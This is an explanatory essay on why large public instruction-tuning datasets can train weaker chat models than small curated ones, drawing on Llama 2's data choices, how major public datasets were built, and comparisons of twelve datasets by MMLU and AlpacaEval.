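# Diversity and quality in instruction-tuning data, and why large public datasets can underperform

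## Instruction tuning and what Llama 2's developers found

Instruction tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers take a model that can already continue any piece of text and train it on requests paired with the answers they want, so that it learns to answer in the same way. Researchers have made these pairs by rewriting older test collections as instructions, volunteers and paid writers have written them from scratch, and other language models have generated them in bulk. By 2023, anyone could download millions of them for free.

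In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models with a chat version. In *Llama 2*, the accompanying paper, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported that they got notably better results when they set aside millions of public examples and used a far smaller number that they had paid people to write. They blamed the public data's "insufficient diversity and quality". This result needs explaining because more training data usually helps a model.

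### From base model to assistant

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous quantity of text. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, and the released models had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of language and fact but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a question, it may add three more, since pages with one question often contain others. Thomas Scialom, who led the Llama 2 work, said in Latent Space's *llama 3*, a podcast interview from July 2024, that without a tuning stage the model just keeps finishing sentences.

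Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests by training it on examples that each pair a prompt with a response. One of Meta's annotators wrote a prompt asking for a poem to help someone memorise the first ten elements of the periodic table, with one line for each, and a response that opens with "Hydrogen comes first as element number one" and continues in rhymed couplets to neon. In a safety example, the prompt asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the response declines and offers constructive feedback instead. Training on the poem makes the model more likely to write that poem for that request. Developers hope that with enough varied pairs, the model will also handle requests that none of the pairs contained.

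Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows instruction tuning. Annotators write a prompt and mark which of two responses sampled from the model they prefer, rather than writing the answer themselves. A separate reward model learns from those choices to score any response, and developers then train the chat model towards responses that score well. Meta's team went through five versions this way. For the earlier ones they relied on rejection sampling, in which the chat model produces several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the chat model trains on that response much as it would on a human-written example. Instruction tuning comes first because RLHF needs a model that already answers passably. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides, also places instruction tuning first after pretraining, to teach the model the format of following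 instructions.

### The training loss

For training, software joins the prompt and the response into one sequence, and the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve instruction datasets, used the standard one:

$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to a response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

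Here $t_j$ is the token in position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that token. If the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 2.30. If training raises the middle probability to 0.5, the loss drops to 1.61. During training, the model always conditions on the response's true earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. In conversations of several turns, every assistant turn counts towards the loss, and the user's turns serve as context.

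The mask $m_j$ removes the prompt's tokens from the sum, so only the response tokens contribute to the loss. A wrong or careless response therefore harms the model directly, because lowering the loss on that example means making the same response more likely, errors included. Prompts affect training less directly, by determining the situations in which the model learns to respond. A dataset full of near-identical prompts trains it to respond in only one situation.

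Some researchers have argued for loosening the convention of masking prompt tokens. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also scores the model on the instruction's tokens, leaving out only the chat template's fixed markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) generalizes this by giving prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights, which are 0 and 1 in ordinary instruction tuning. The reason for adjusting the weights is that a model with no training signal from prompts may struggle to understand unfamiliar ones, while full weight on the responses may lead it to overfit their common patterns. Llama 2's developers used the conventional mask.

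### Two kinds of test

Researchers compare instruction-tuning datasets by tuning the same base model on each and testing the resulting models. Some of the tests are benchmarks with fixed answers. MMLU, which appears in nearly every study of this subject, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. GSM is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Coding benchmarks test whether short programs written by the model work. A computer can mark the answers, which leaves little room for dispute about the results.

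Open-ended requests, such as one for a poem about the elements, have no single correct answer, so researchers ask people to compare responses or, to save money, use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval is a widely used test with a model judge. Its 805 prompts come from five earlier test sets. Each prompt goes to the model under test and to a reference model, and a version of GPT-4 estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so a reference model compared with itself scores 50. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's Davinci-003 as the reference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so its win rates can't be compared with those from 2023.

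Model judges also favor longer responses. Dubois and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, then to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary responses rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they used a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the response, how the two responses differ in length, and how hard the prompt is. Setting the length difference to zero then estimates the win rate between responses of equal length. With this correction, win rates in the same experiment ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Researchers now often report both raw and corrected win rates, as in *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training. Results from 2023 are raw win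 rates, which gave an advantage to datasets with long responses.

Whether a dataset underperforms can depend on the test, because benchmarks and judges can rank the same datasets in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA, Llama 2's predecessor, on each of their twelve datasets. A sample of FLAN V2, a large public collection, produced the highest MMLU score of any single dataset (50.6, up from 42.3 for the base model) but the lowest AlpacaEval win rate (3.2%). Open Assistant 1, a set of conversations that people wrote from scratch, barely raised the MMLU score (to 43.3) but produced a 58.1% win rate on AlpacaEval.

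### What Meta's team did

Touvron and colleagues started with public data, including FLAN, a collection for which Google researchers had recast existing language-processing datasets as instructions. Looking more widely, they found that third-party data was plentiful but that many of the sources lacked diversity and quality, "in particular for aligning LLMs towards dialogue-style instructions". That qualification matters because Meta was building a chat assistant to compete with ChatGPT. A collection can be poor for that purpose but still help a model answer examination questions, as FLAN V2 did in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

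Llama 2's developers first commissioned several thousand examples from outside vendors. Results improved when they trained on these instead of the millions of examples in public datasets. They concluded that tens of thousands of examples were enough for high-quality results and stopped at 27,540. They described the finding as similar in spirit to LIMA, another 2023 project, whose developers had tuned a model on a small set of carefully chosen examples. Nathan Lambert observed in *Llama 2*, an Interconnects newsletter post from the week of the release, that the figure was close to what Anthropic had reported and what OpenAI was rumoured to use, on the order of 10,000.

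Training on such a set is brief compared with pretraining. Touvron and colleagues made two passes over 27,540 examples in batches of 64 sequences, which comes to fewer than 900 updates of the model's parameters. Pretraining had taken about 500,000 updates, with 4 million tokens in each batch. Almost all of the chat model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or rhyme must therefore have come from pretraining.

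Each example required considerable work. Prospective annotators took four tests. The first was a timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, with a pass mark of 90% on its opening part. In the second, they had to agree with Meta's view on at least 80% of 42 questions, many of them about sensitive topics. The third checked whether they graded and ranked answers as Meta's team did. For the fourth, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, and the team scored these responses by hand. Meta told those who passed to write responses that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness first when these aims conflicted. Content managers then reviewed the examples. They approved those that fitted the earlier dialogue, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no language errors and broke no safety rules. They could fix small faults themselves,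 and they sent back anything that needed major changes.

However, Touvron and colleagues noticed that data from different annotation platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance. Evidently, data can vary in quality even when people write it and vendors are paid to supply it. Touvron and colleagues took the differences in performance as a reason to check data from every supplier.

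The team next took 180 examples, compared the human-written responses with those from its own tuned model, and found the model's "often competitive". If the model could already write about as well as the annotators, paying them to write more was a poor use of money, so the team moved its effort to preference data and eventually collected about 1.4 million comparisons. Scialom made a stronger claim on Latent Space. He recalled having an annotation budget in the millions of dollars and planning to buy another 100,000 written examples. A few weeks in, human evaluators were comparing the two sets of responses, and "most of the time the model was better". He first suspected that the annotators were bad, but after looking he decided that the model was good. Where the two accounts differ, the paper's milder wording is safer to rely on, because the interview took place a year after the event.

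Touvron and colleagues also offer an explanation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce annotators' responses, which vary in quality, so the model learns the poorly written ones along with the rest. Its best work also can't exceed that of the most skilled annotator. Choosing between two responses is easier than writing one. Scialom, for example, says he writes terrible haiku but can tell which of two he prefers. Comparisons can thus push a model away from its worst responses and past what its annotators could have written. On this account, 27,540 written examples was the point at which comparisons became the better data to buy. Meta did not report training on 50,000 or 100,000 written examples and finding no further gain.

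### What the account leaves open

Touvron and colleagues report the effect of changing the instruction data only by saying that results "notably improved." They don't include a table comparing a model tuned on public data with one tuned on their own, give the size of the difference, or mention whether people, a reward model or a benchmark detected it. The paper gives more detail elsewhere, including reward model results broken down by how strongly annotators preferred one response, and human ratings of the finished chat models on some 4,000 prompts. But the finished models had also been through RLHF, so their ratings can't show how much the change of instruction data contributed.

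The developers also don't name a dataset that failed. FLAN is the only instruction collection they mention having used, and they say that "many" third-party sources fell short, so some may not have. Lambert noted in Interconnects at the time that the paper doesn't describe how to filter the public data to find the good part. He wrote that everyone knew some of the open datasets were biased and strange, but not how to fix them easily, and he suspected that a lot of manual labour was involved.

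Meta's team did use public data to train the reward models. They began with about 1.5 million comparisons from open preference datasets and kept these in the mixture after their own comparisons arrived, because they saw no harm from them and thought they might help the reward model to generalise. The difference in treatment may be because instruction tuning teaches a model to produce the response itself, while a reward model learns only that one response beat another, so a mediocre response can still be informative.

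The team's aims were also narrow. Scialom told Latent Space that they had concentrated on helpfulness and following instructions, and had collected no annotations for code, reasoning or languages other than English. He said that in the months after the release, other groups trained open models largely on GPT-4's output and got better results in reasoning, mathematics and coding. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their human evaluation contained no coding or reasoning prompts. Tens of thousands of examples may have been enough for pleasant and competent conversation in English but too few for a model meant for a wider range of tasks.

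The hardest problem is that the vendor data differed from the public data in several ways at once: who wrote it, how carefully, the range of prompts, how conversational the style was, and the quantity. Any of these could have produced the improvement, and the paper includes none of the fairly inexpensive experiments that would have separated them. Tuning a model on 27,540 randomly chosen public examples would have shown whether size mattered. Tuning on the vendors' prompts with worse responses would have isolated response quality, and tuning on good responses to a narrow set of prompts would have isolated prompt diversity.

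The developers named both poor quality and limited diversity as faults, but they document their attention to quality far better. The passage that reports the finding is titled "Quality Is All You Need", and the admission tests, writing guidelines and reviewers' checklist all concern the responses or the people writing them. Touvron and colleagues give no target, measurement or breakdown by topic or task for the diversity of the prompts in the 27,540 examples, so readers cannot check whether Meta's own data was more diverse than the data it replaced.

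## How the public datasets were built

Meta didn't list the datasets it tried, so readers can't check its complaint against them. But the makers of the main public datasets described their methods in some detail, and a few audited the results. The methods went wrong in different ways. *LongForge* (2026) found the same pattern in seven newer, more specialised instruction datasets for long documents. Their main defects fell into six categories, and no dataset did badly in every category.

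### Templates applied to research datasets

Long before chat assistants, researchers had built hundreds of datasets for testing language software, each for a single task such as translation or judging whether a film review is positive. One of them, SNLI, contains 570,000 pairs of English sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. Annotators labeled each pair by whether the hypothesis must be true, might be true or can't be true if the premise is true. The items contain nothing that looks like a request.

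A template supplies the request. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, give one that reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with the responses "yes", "maybe" and "no" standing for the three labels. For an item with the premise "A man is playing a guitar", the hypothesis "A man is asleep" and the label for a contradiction, software inserts the two sentences to make the prompt, and the response is "no". The same template works on every other item, so ten templates can turn SNLI into 5.7 million examples. These all use the same question in slightly different words, and if every template offers the same answers, there are only three different responses.

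At Google, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) built FLAN from 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each, as described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. The Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, was a more open effort, in which 36 contributors used a shared editing tool to write 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Its guidelines, described in *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), encouraged contributors to write at least five differently worded templates per dataset. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Its 88 contributors wrote more detailed instructions, averaging 57 words compared with FLAN's eight, and added examples of right and wrong answers.

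Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, then merged all three into Flan 2022, which other researchers call FLAN V2. They also listed the sizes of earlier collections, including xP3, a multilingual relative of P3. The last column below shows the average number of examples per task in each collection. These figures are estimates because each project defined a task in its own way.

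| Collection | Tasks | Examples | Examples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021 | 62 | 4.4 million | 71,000 |
| P3 | 62 | 12 million | 194,000 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,613 | 5 million | 3,100 |
| xP3 | 71 | 81 million | 1.1 million |
| Flan 2022 | 1,836 | 15 million | 8,200 |

xP3 has the most examples of these collections but fewer than a twentieth as many tasks as Super-NaturalInstructions. The number of examples in a dataset is therefore a very poor guide to how many kinds of request a model will be trained on.

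The developers limited large sources so that they wouldn't crowd out small ones. Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 examples from any dataset, and examples beyond the first 3,000 didn't increase its sampling weight. Wang, Mishra and colleagues kept at most 6,500 items per task. Such caps balance the sources, but they can't add a kind of request that no source contained. Research datasets lean heavily towards classification, because a computer can mark a label, and this leaves less room for requests such as help with an awkward email.

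The template method also limits the responses. Nayak and colleagues told contributors to put only the answer in the response and to move any lead-in, such as "The answer is", to the prompt. They did this because variations in format had made it unclear which response a prompt called for. But a model trained on bare answers gets no practice in explaining them. Wang, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are skewed towards short responses and English.

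An automatic check screened each proposed task for faults such as duplicate items and imbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed the instruction, usually over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers gave further feedback on English tasks. Most of this effort went into making the instructions clear. Many of the 5 million answers came straight from existing datasets, so mislabelled items in those datasets became wrong responses in the collection.

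These collections achieved their developers' aim, which was a model that could perform a language-processing task it hadn't trained on, given only a description. To test this, Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. For each cluster they tested, they tuned a separate model without that cluster's data. These models beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no examples in the prompt. Webson and colleagues matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with a model about a sixteenth of its size.

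Most of those unseen tasks, however, were also research datasets formatted with templates, and the format seems to have mattered. When Wang, Mishra and colleagues tested T0, the model trained on P3, on their own unseen tasks, it did only slightly better than a similar model with no instruction tuning. They suspected that the prompts in T0's training data were too different in style from theirs. If so, a chat message would differ even more from that training data.

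### People writing from scratch

Writing new examples by hand avoids the research formats but produces fewer of them. In 2023 the software company Databricks released a dataset called Dolly along with a model of the same name. Willison, in the blog post *Free Dolly*, was struck that the company hadn't relied on GPT-3's output, as others had. Instead it recruited 5,000 of its employees to help write 15,000 prompt–response pairs, which it published under a Creative Commons licence. Montti, writing for Search Engine Journal, reported that the employees wrote in eight categories and could consult no website except Wikipedia. Databricks acknowledged that the dataset might contain some of Wikipedia's biases.

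Databricks later removed the bracketed footnote marks that employees had copied into databricks-dolly-15k along with Wikipedia's text. In a separate correction, it deleted entries in which the response merely repeated the instruction. The change notes don't include counts for either correction. These faults are small, but a model tuned on the uncorrected file could have learned to put footnote marks in its answers.

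OpenAssistant was a much bigger volunteer project. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 people contributed through a website that divided the work into small jobs. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others continued the conversation from any of those replies, so each prompt grew into a tree of messages. Volunteers also rated messages and ranked competing replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

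Many of these messages are prompts that nobody answered. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 contain just an opening prompt, and only 10,968 are complete. Volunteers liked writing prompts so much that the organisers had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. The dataset's size was limited by a shortage of good responses, not of prompts. Replying as the assistant took more care and often some research, so the website awarded extra points for it.

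Volunteers also screened one another's work. In a sample of 74,781 messages, the project had removed 3,422, or just under 5%. Deleting a message also deleted every reply beneath it, so not all of the removed messages were bad. Kilcher and colleagues say some contributors may have used automated tools to write their entries, despite efforts to keep copied text out. The dataset includes 8,576 messages that the project marks as synthetic.

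The narrow pool of contributors is a bigger worry for diversity. A small number of enthusiasts wrote a large share of the messages. English is the most common language. Spanish is second because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Only 270 people responded, and the organisers advertised the survey on the project's Discord channel, so the figures describe the most active members better than the whole group, but those members also wrote the most. Kilcher and colleagues conclude that the heaviest contributors' values and interests are probably over-represented. Dolly's contributors were also a narrow group, since they all worked for one software company.

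### Models writing from seed examples

A language model can write examples faster and more cheaply than people can. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example, and used GPT-3 to produce tens of thousands more for about $600. GPT-3 was then a base model, so they gave it text to continue rather than asking it for new tasks.

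A program drew eight instructions from the pool, six from the human-written tasks and two from those GPT-3 had already produced, and put them in a numbered list ending with "Task 9:", which GPT-3 continued. For each new instruction, a second query determined whether the task was classification, and a third had GPT-3 write an input and a response. GPT-3 wrote the input first for most tasks, but this worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences that had none. Wang, Kordi and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification, so that GPT-3 listed the possible labels and then wrote an input to fit each one. New tasks that passed a set of filters joined the pool, and the process repeated.

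The most important filter was for similarity. An instruction could enter the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there was below 0.7. For two texts $a$ and $b$, the usual form of this score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths in words and $\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)$ is the length of the longest run of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea". The new instruction "Write a short poem about a dog" shares five words in order with it, and both are seven words long, so the score is 10/14, or 0.71. The filter rejects it. "Compose some brief verses on the ocean" shares only "the" and scores 0.14, so it gets in, although it asks for the same thing as the original. The filter is good at removing near-copies, but it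 compares wording rather than meaning, and a pool can pass it while containing the same request many times over.

GPT-3 produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 inputs and responses. To measure their variety, Wang, Kordi and colleagues used a parser to identify the main verb and its object in each instruction where it could. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered only 14% of the set, which they took as a sign of diversity. They were more cautious about rare requests, because a model is likely to generate the kinds of task that were most common in its pretraining data. The model is also more likely to generate coding tasks if the seeds include some. Unnatural Instructions, a similar project from the same month, took its seeds from Super-NaturalInstructions and produced a different mix of tasks.

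Wang, Kordi and colleagues also audited the quality of their data, which few others did at the time. One of them examined 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one input and response for each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the response correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at writing tasks than at completing them. If the sample is representative, around 35,000 of the 82,439 responses are wrong or unacceptable, though with only 200 examples the true number could be several thousand higher or lower. Some failures are odd. When asked "What is your salary?", GPT-3 responded with a fragment of Python code that returns a salary. When asked to identify the best-paid of six job candidates, it gave a meaningless list of numbers for each person and the answer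 "Highest salary".

Wang, Kordi and colleagues argued that even flawed examples were useful, because most had the right format or were partly correct. GPT-3 followed instructions far better after training on them, which gives this some support. But the errors limited the improvement. When the researchers kept the prompts and had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite every response, the tuned model improved by a further 10%.

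*Alpaca*, a Stanford project from March 2023 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), used Self-Instruct's 175 seeds and a simplified version of its loop, but with a stronger model from the beginning. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which already followed instructions, wrote 52,000 examples for under $500. The team published no audit like the one for Self-Instruct, but noted that their tuned model often stated falsehoods, such as that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam. A model trained on another model's output also picks up its style. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which the team attributed to text-davinci-003's shorter answers.

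Licensing was another obstacle. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, and Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research partly for that reason. Meta was building a rival to ChatGPT, so it had reason to avoid such data regardless of its quality. Touvron and colleagues don't say whether this affected their choice. Kilcher and colleagues, who were promoting a human-written alternative, objected instead that generated datasets were limited in complexity and creativity because they grow from a fixed list of instruction types.

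### Logs of real conversations

Conversations between people and chatbots contain prompts that somebody actually wanted answered. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. When Wang and colleagues compared twelve datasets, they found ShareGPT users asking for help with programming, résumé formatting, pronunciation and fan fiction, a mix that researchers probably would not have come up with themselves. The conversations also have several turns, unlike anything in FLAN or Alpaca.

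The developers of Vicuna, an early open chat model, trained it on ShareGPT conversations but never released their exact dataset, so other researchers have used an unofficial copy. Wang and colleagues followed Vicuna's practice of splitting long conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens, which produced 168,864 examples from a smaller number of conversations. A block from the middle of a conversation can begin with a request that makes no sense without the earlier turns, and the model then trains on the response without that context.

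The people in these chat logs don't represent the general public. ShareGPT's users were early adopters of ChatGPT, and they posted only the conversations they thought worth sharing. WildChat, released in 2024, doesn't depend on users to choose which conversations to share. Its developers offered a free chatbot built on OpenAI's models to people who agreed to be recorded, and published about a million of their conversations, including uninteresting ones. But the chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models and data, whose visitors tended to be technically minded.

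Logs also contain a lot of repetition. People resend a prompt when they dislike the answer, and users share popular prompts with each other. WildChat has many copies of one long template that asks for image descriptions for the image generator Midjourney. Such duplicates make a dataset larger without making it more diverse, and they give the most persistent users more influence over the model, much as the most active volunteers had in OpenAssistant.

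### Datasets made from other datasets

Developers often combine several datasets because each method misses something that another supplies. The result depends on the proportions. Wang and colleagues joined seven of their twelve datasets end to end, for about 491,000 examples in total. ShareGPT made up 34% of the mixture, FLAN V2 and a set of worked reasoning problems together made up 41%, and Dolly made up 3%. They had first cut FLAN V2 to a sample of 100,000 examples. If they had used all 15 million, FLAN V2 would have made up about 97% of the mixture.

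Longpre and colleagues found that proportions matter even among template datasets. They balanced the weights of the sources in Flan 2022, and the model did worse on every type of test they used when they removed this balancing. They also warned that adding more tasks from one source can stop helping, and gave Super-NaturalInstructions as an example.

Datasets assembled from other datasets can overlap in ways that are hard to see. Wang and colleagues left Super-NaturalInstructions out of their mixture because FLAN V2 already contained most of its tasks. It is harder to trace where the examples came from in OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of about a million from late 2023 that the developer known as Teknium assembled from more than a dozen open datasets. GPT-4 wrote most of the responses, so they are far better than GPT-3's were in 2022, but many of the prompts come from older datasets and are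 no more varied than before. The largest listed component, SlimOrca, consists of GPT-4's answers to roughly half a million FLAN prompts, and other components reuse prompts from Alpaca, Unnatural Instructions and ShareGPT.

Combining sources also combines their errors and formats. *Mimir* (2026), which trained a small language model on openly licensed data, found that existing instruction datasets often contained answers that were false, irrelevant or badly formatted. It repaired these answers instead of discarding the examples. It also had to convert the datasets that show a model using software tools to a single format before training, because each recorded tool calls differently.

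## Why large public datasets can train weak chat models

Wang and colleagues' study of twelve datasets partly substitutes for the comparison that Meta never published. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for two passes over each dataset and ran the same six tests on the resulting models. They also recorded the average length of the prompts and responses in each dataset, and these lengths explain much of why some datasets produced poor chat models.

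### Twelve datasets and one base model

The table lists the datasets from best to worst on AlpacaEval. Lengths are averages in tokens, and the ratio is average response length divided by average prompt length. GPT4-Alpaca combines Alpaca's prompts with responses from GPT-4. Code-Alpaca applies Alpaca's method to programming, and Baize consists of ChatGPT's conversations with itself. The worked reasoning problems come from the same collection as FLAN V2.

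| Dataset | Examples | Prompt length | Response length | Ratio | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 71.0 | 357.8 | 5.0 | 49.3 | 70.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 52,002 | 28.0 | 161.8 | 5.8 | 46.9 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant 1 | 34,795 | 34.8 | 212.5 | 6.1 | 43.3 | 58.1% |
| Baize | 210,311 | 17.6 | 52.8 | 3.0 | 43.7 | 21.9% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 27.8 | 64.6 | 2.3 | 45.0 | 21.9% |
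| Code-Alpaca | 20,022 | 35.6 | 67.8 | 1.9 | 42.5 | 15.8% |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 118.1 | 91.3 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 13.7% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 68,478 | 107.8 | 23.6 | 0.2 | 46.4 | 8.4% |
| Worked reasoning | 100,000 | 266.0 | 53.2 | 0.2 | 44.2 | 6.0% |
| Self-Instruct | 82,439 | 41.5 | 29.3 | 0.7 | 30.4 | 5.0% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 96,913 | 291.1 | 38.7 | 0.1 | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| FLAN V2 | 100,000 | 355.7 | 31.2 | 0.1 | 50.6 | 3.2% |

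Models trained on FLAN V2 and Super-NaturalInstructions had the two best MMLU scores and the two worst win rates. A model can do well on both tests, though. The ShareGPT model came within 1.3 points of the FLAN V2 model on MMLU and won 70.5% of its comparisons. Dataset size didn't help much. Baize is the largest dataset here, but its model won 21.9% of the time, while the model trained on Open Assistant 1, which has a sixth as many examples, won 58.1%. Win rates with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a similar range, from 3.1% for FLAN V2 to 62.4% for ShareGPT.

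Some datasets also made the base model worse at things it could already do. On BBH, a set of 23 difficult tasks, most of which need several steps of reasoning, LLaMA scored 39.3 before tuning and 4.5 after tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions. Tuning on Self-Instruct lowered the MMLU score from 42.3 to 30.4, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the dataset's poor responses, written by base GPT-3, were the cause. That fits the audit by Self-Instruct's developers, who accepted only 58% of the responses they sampled. But wrong answers can't be the main problem with FLAN V2, because they should have lowered its MMLU score too.

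### Few tokens to learn from

The usual loss counts only response tokens, so the number of examples can be a misleading measure of how much training a dataset provides. The 100,000 FLAN V2 responses average 31.2 tokens, for a total of 3.1 million. GPT4-Alpaca has about half as many examples, but its 52,002 responses average 161.8 tokens, for a total of 8.4 million.

Training on the FLAN V2 sample also takes more compute. One pass processes 38.7 million tokens, but 92% of them are in prompts, which are excluded from the loss. One pass over GPT4-Alpaca processes 9.9 million tokens, 85% of which count toward the loss.

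Having few response tokens may also make overfitting easier. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* tuned Llama 2 7B on 13,533 examples selected from FLAN V2 and Dolly. The model won 4.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with the usual loss and 9.8% when the loss also included the prompt tokens. On LIMA, a small hand-picked dataset with long responses, the change made almost no difference (33.1% and 32.9%). Models trained with the prompts in the loss had a higher loss on their training data but a lower one on new data, and their outputs resembled the training examples less, as one would expect if they had memorised less.

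Still, 9.8% is a poor result, and the LIMA model reached about 33% after training on only 1,030 examples. Win rates in the Camels comparison don't match the response-token totals either. Alpaca contains 3.4 million response tokens, hardly more than the FLAN V2 sample, yet its model won 21.9% of comparisons, while the FLAN V2 model won 3.2%. Dolly contains only 1.4 million, and its model won 13.7%. Having too few response tokens hurts a model, but it doesn't explain most of the gap.

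### The ratio of response to prompt

In October 2026, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, looked at the balance between prompt and response rather than the total. They wanted to know which simple measurement of an example best predicts its usefulness for training, and they compared four:

- the example's total length
- the ratio of response length to prompt length
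- the rarity of the words in the response
- the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, calculated from embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together)

For each measurement, they sorted a sample of the data from low to high, split it into three parts with about the same number of tokens, and tuned a separate model on each part. They did this with two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets (FLAN and Natural Instructions), for a total of 48 training runs. They compared the tuned models mainly by perplexity on held-out examples, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct responses.

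The response ratio was the most reliable predictor. The part with the highest ratios generally gave the lowest perplexity, and the gap between it and the other two parts was wider than for the other measurements. Necula and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 score answers to 100 held-out prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores showed a similar trend, but they overlapped too much across the three parts to add much evidence.

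Similarity between prompt and response looked like a strong alternative to the response ratio on Natural Instructions, where the most similar examples were the most useful. On FLAN, however, the middle part of the similarity ranking did best. Necula and colleagues found that this part contained 49.2% of FLAN's highest-ratio examples, so they ran a cross-ablation to test whether those examples were responsible. When they removed the highest-ratio examples and sorted the rest by similarity again, the middle part lost its advantage for Qwen. When they instead removed the most similar examples and sorted the rest by ratio, the results barely changed. The response ratio therefore accounted for much of similarity's apparent value, but was itself useful largely independently of similarity.

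A single source can supply examples with very high and very low ratios of response length to prompt length. One high-ratio FLAN example asks for a positive Yelp review, and the response is a full review. A low-ratio example provides a long review and asks for its sentiment, and the response is "positive".

Necula and colleagues used only one random seed, a tenth of each training set and models of at most 9 billion parameters. Their design also nearly guarantees the result. If the three parts contain equal numbers of tokens, the high-ratio part must contain many more response tokens. In FLAN, the median high-ratio example has a 44-token prompt and a 24.5-token response, while the median for the rest is a 113.5-token prompt and a 3-token response. By these medians, responses make up more than a third of the tokens in the high-ratio part and under 3% in the others. The experiment therefore can't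 separate the benefit of more response tokens from the benefit of a different kind of task. It also didn't test chat, because the held-out examples came from the same two collections as the training data.

In the Camels table, ranking the twelve datasets by their ratios gives almost the same order as ranking them by win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests chat. The rank correlation is about 0.95, compared with about 0.81 for response length alone. Twelve datasets are too few to prove much, and the ratio does not predict scores on MMLU, where the dataset with the lowest ratio scored highest.

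### Short answers as a habit

A model also learns when to stop. Every training response ends with a special marker, which the model learns to predict like any other token. Many responses in FLAN V2 are just a label or a short phrase, and these train the model to stop almost immediately. This works for a multiple-choice question, but a request for travel advice needs a longer answer.

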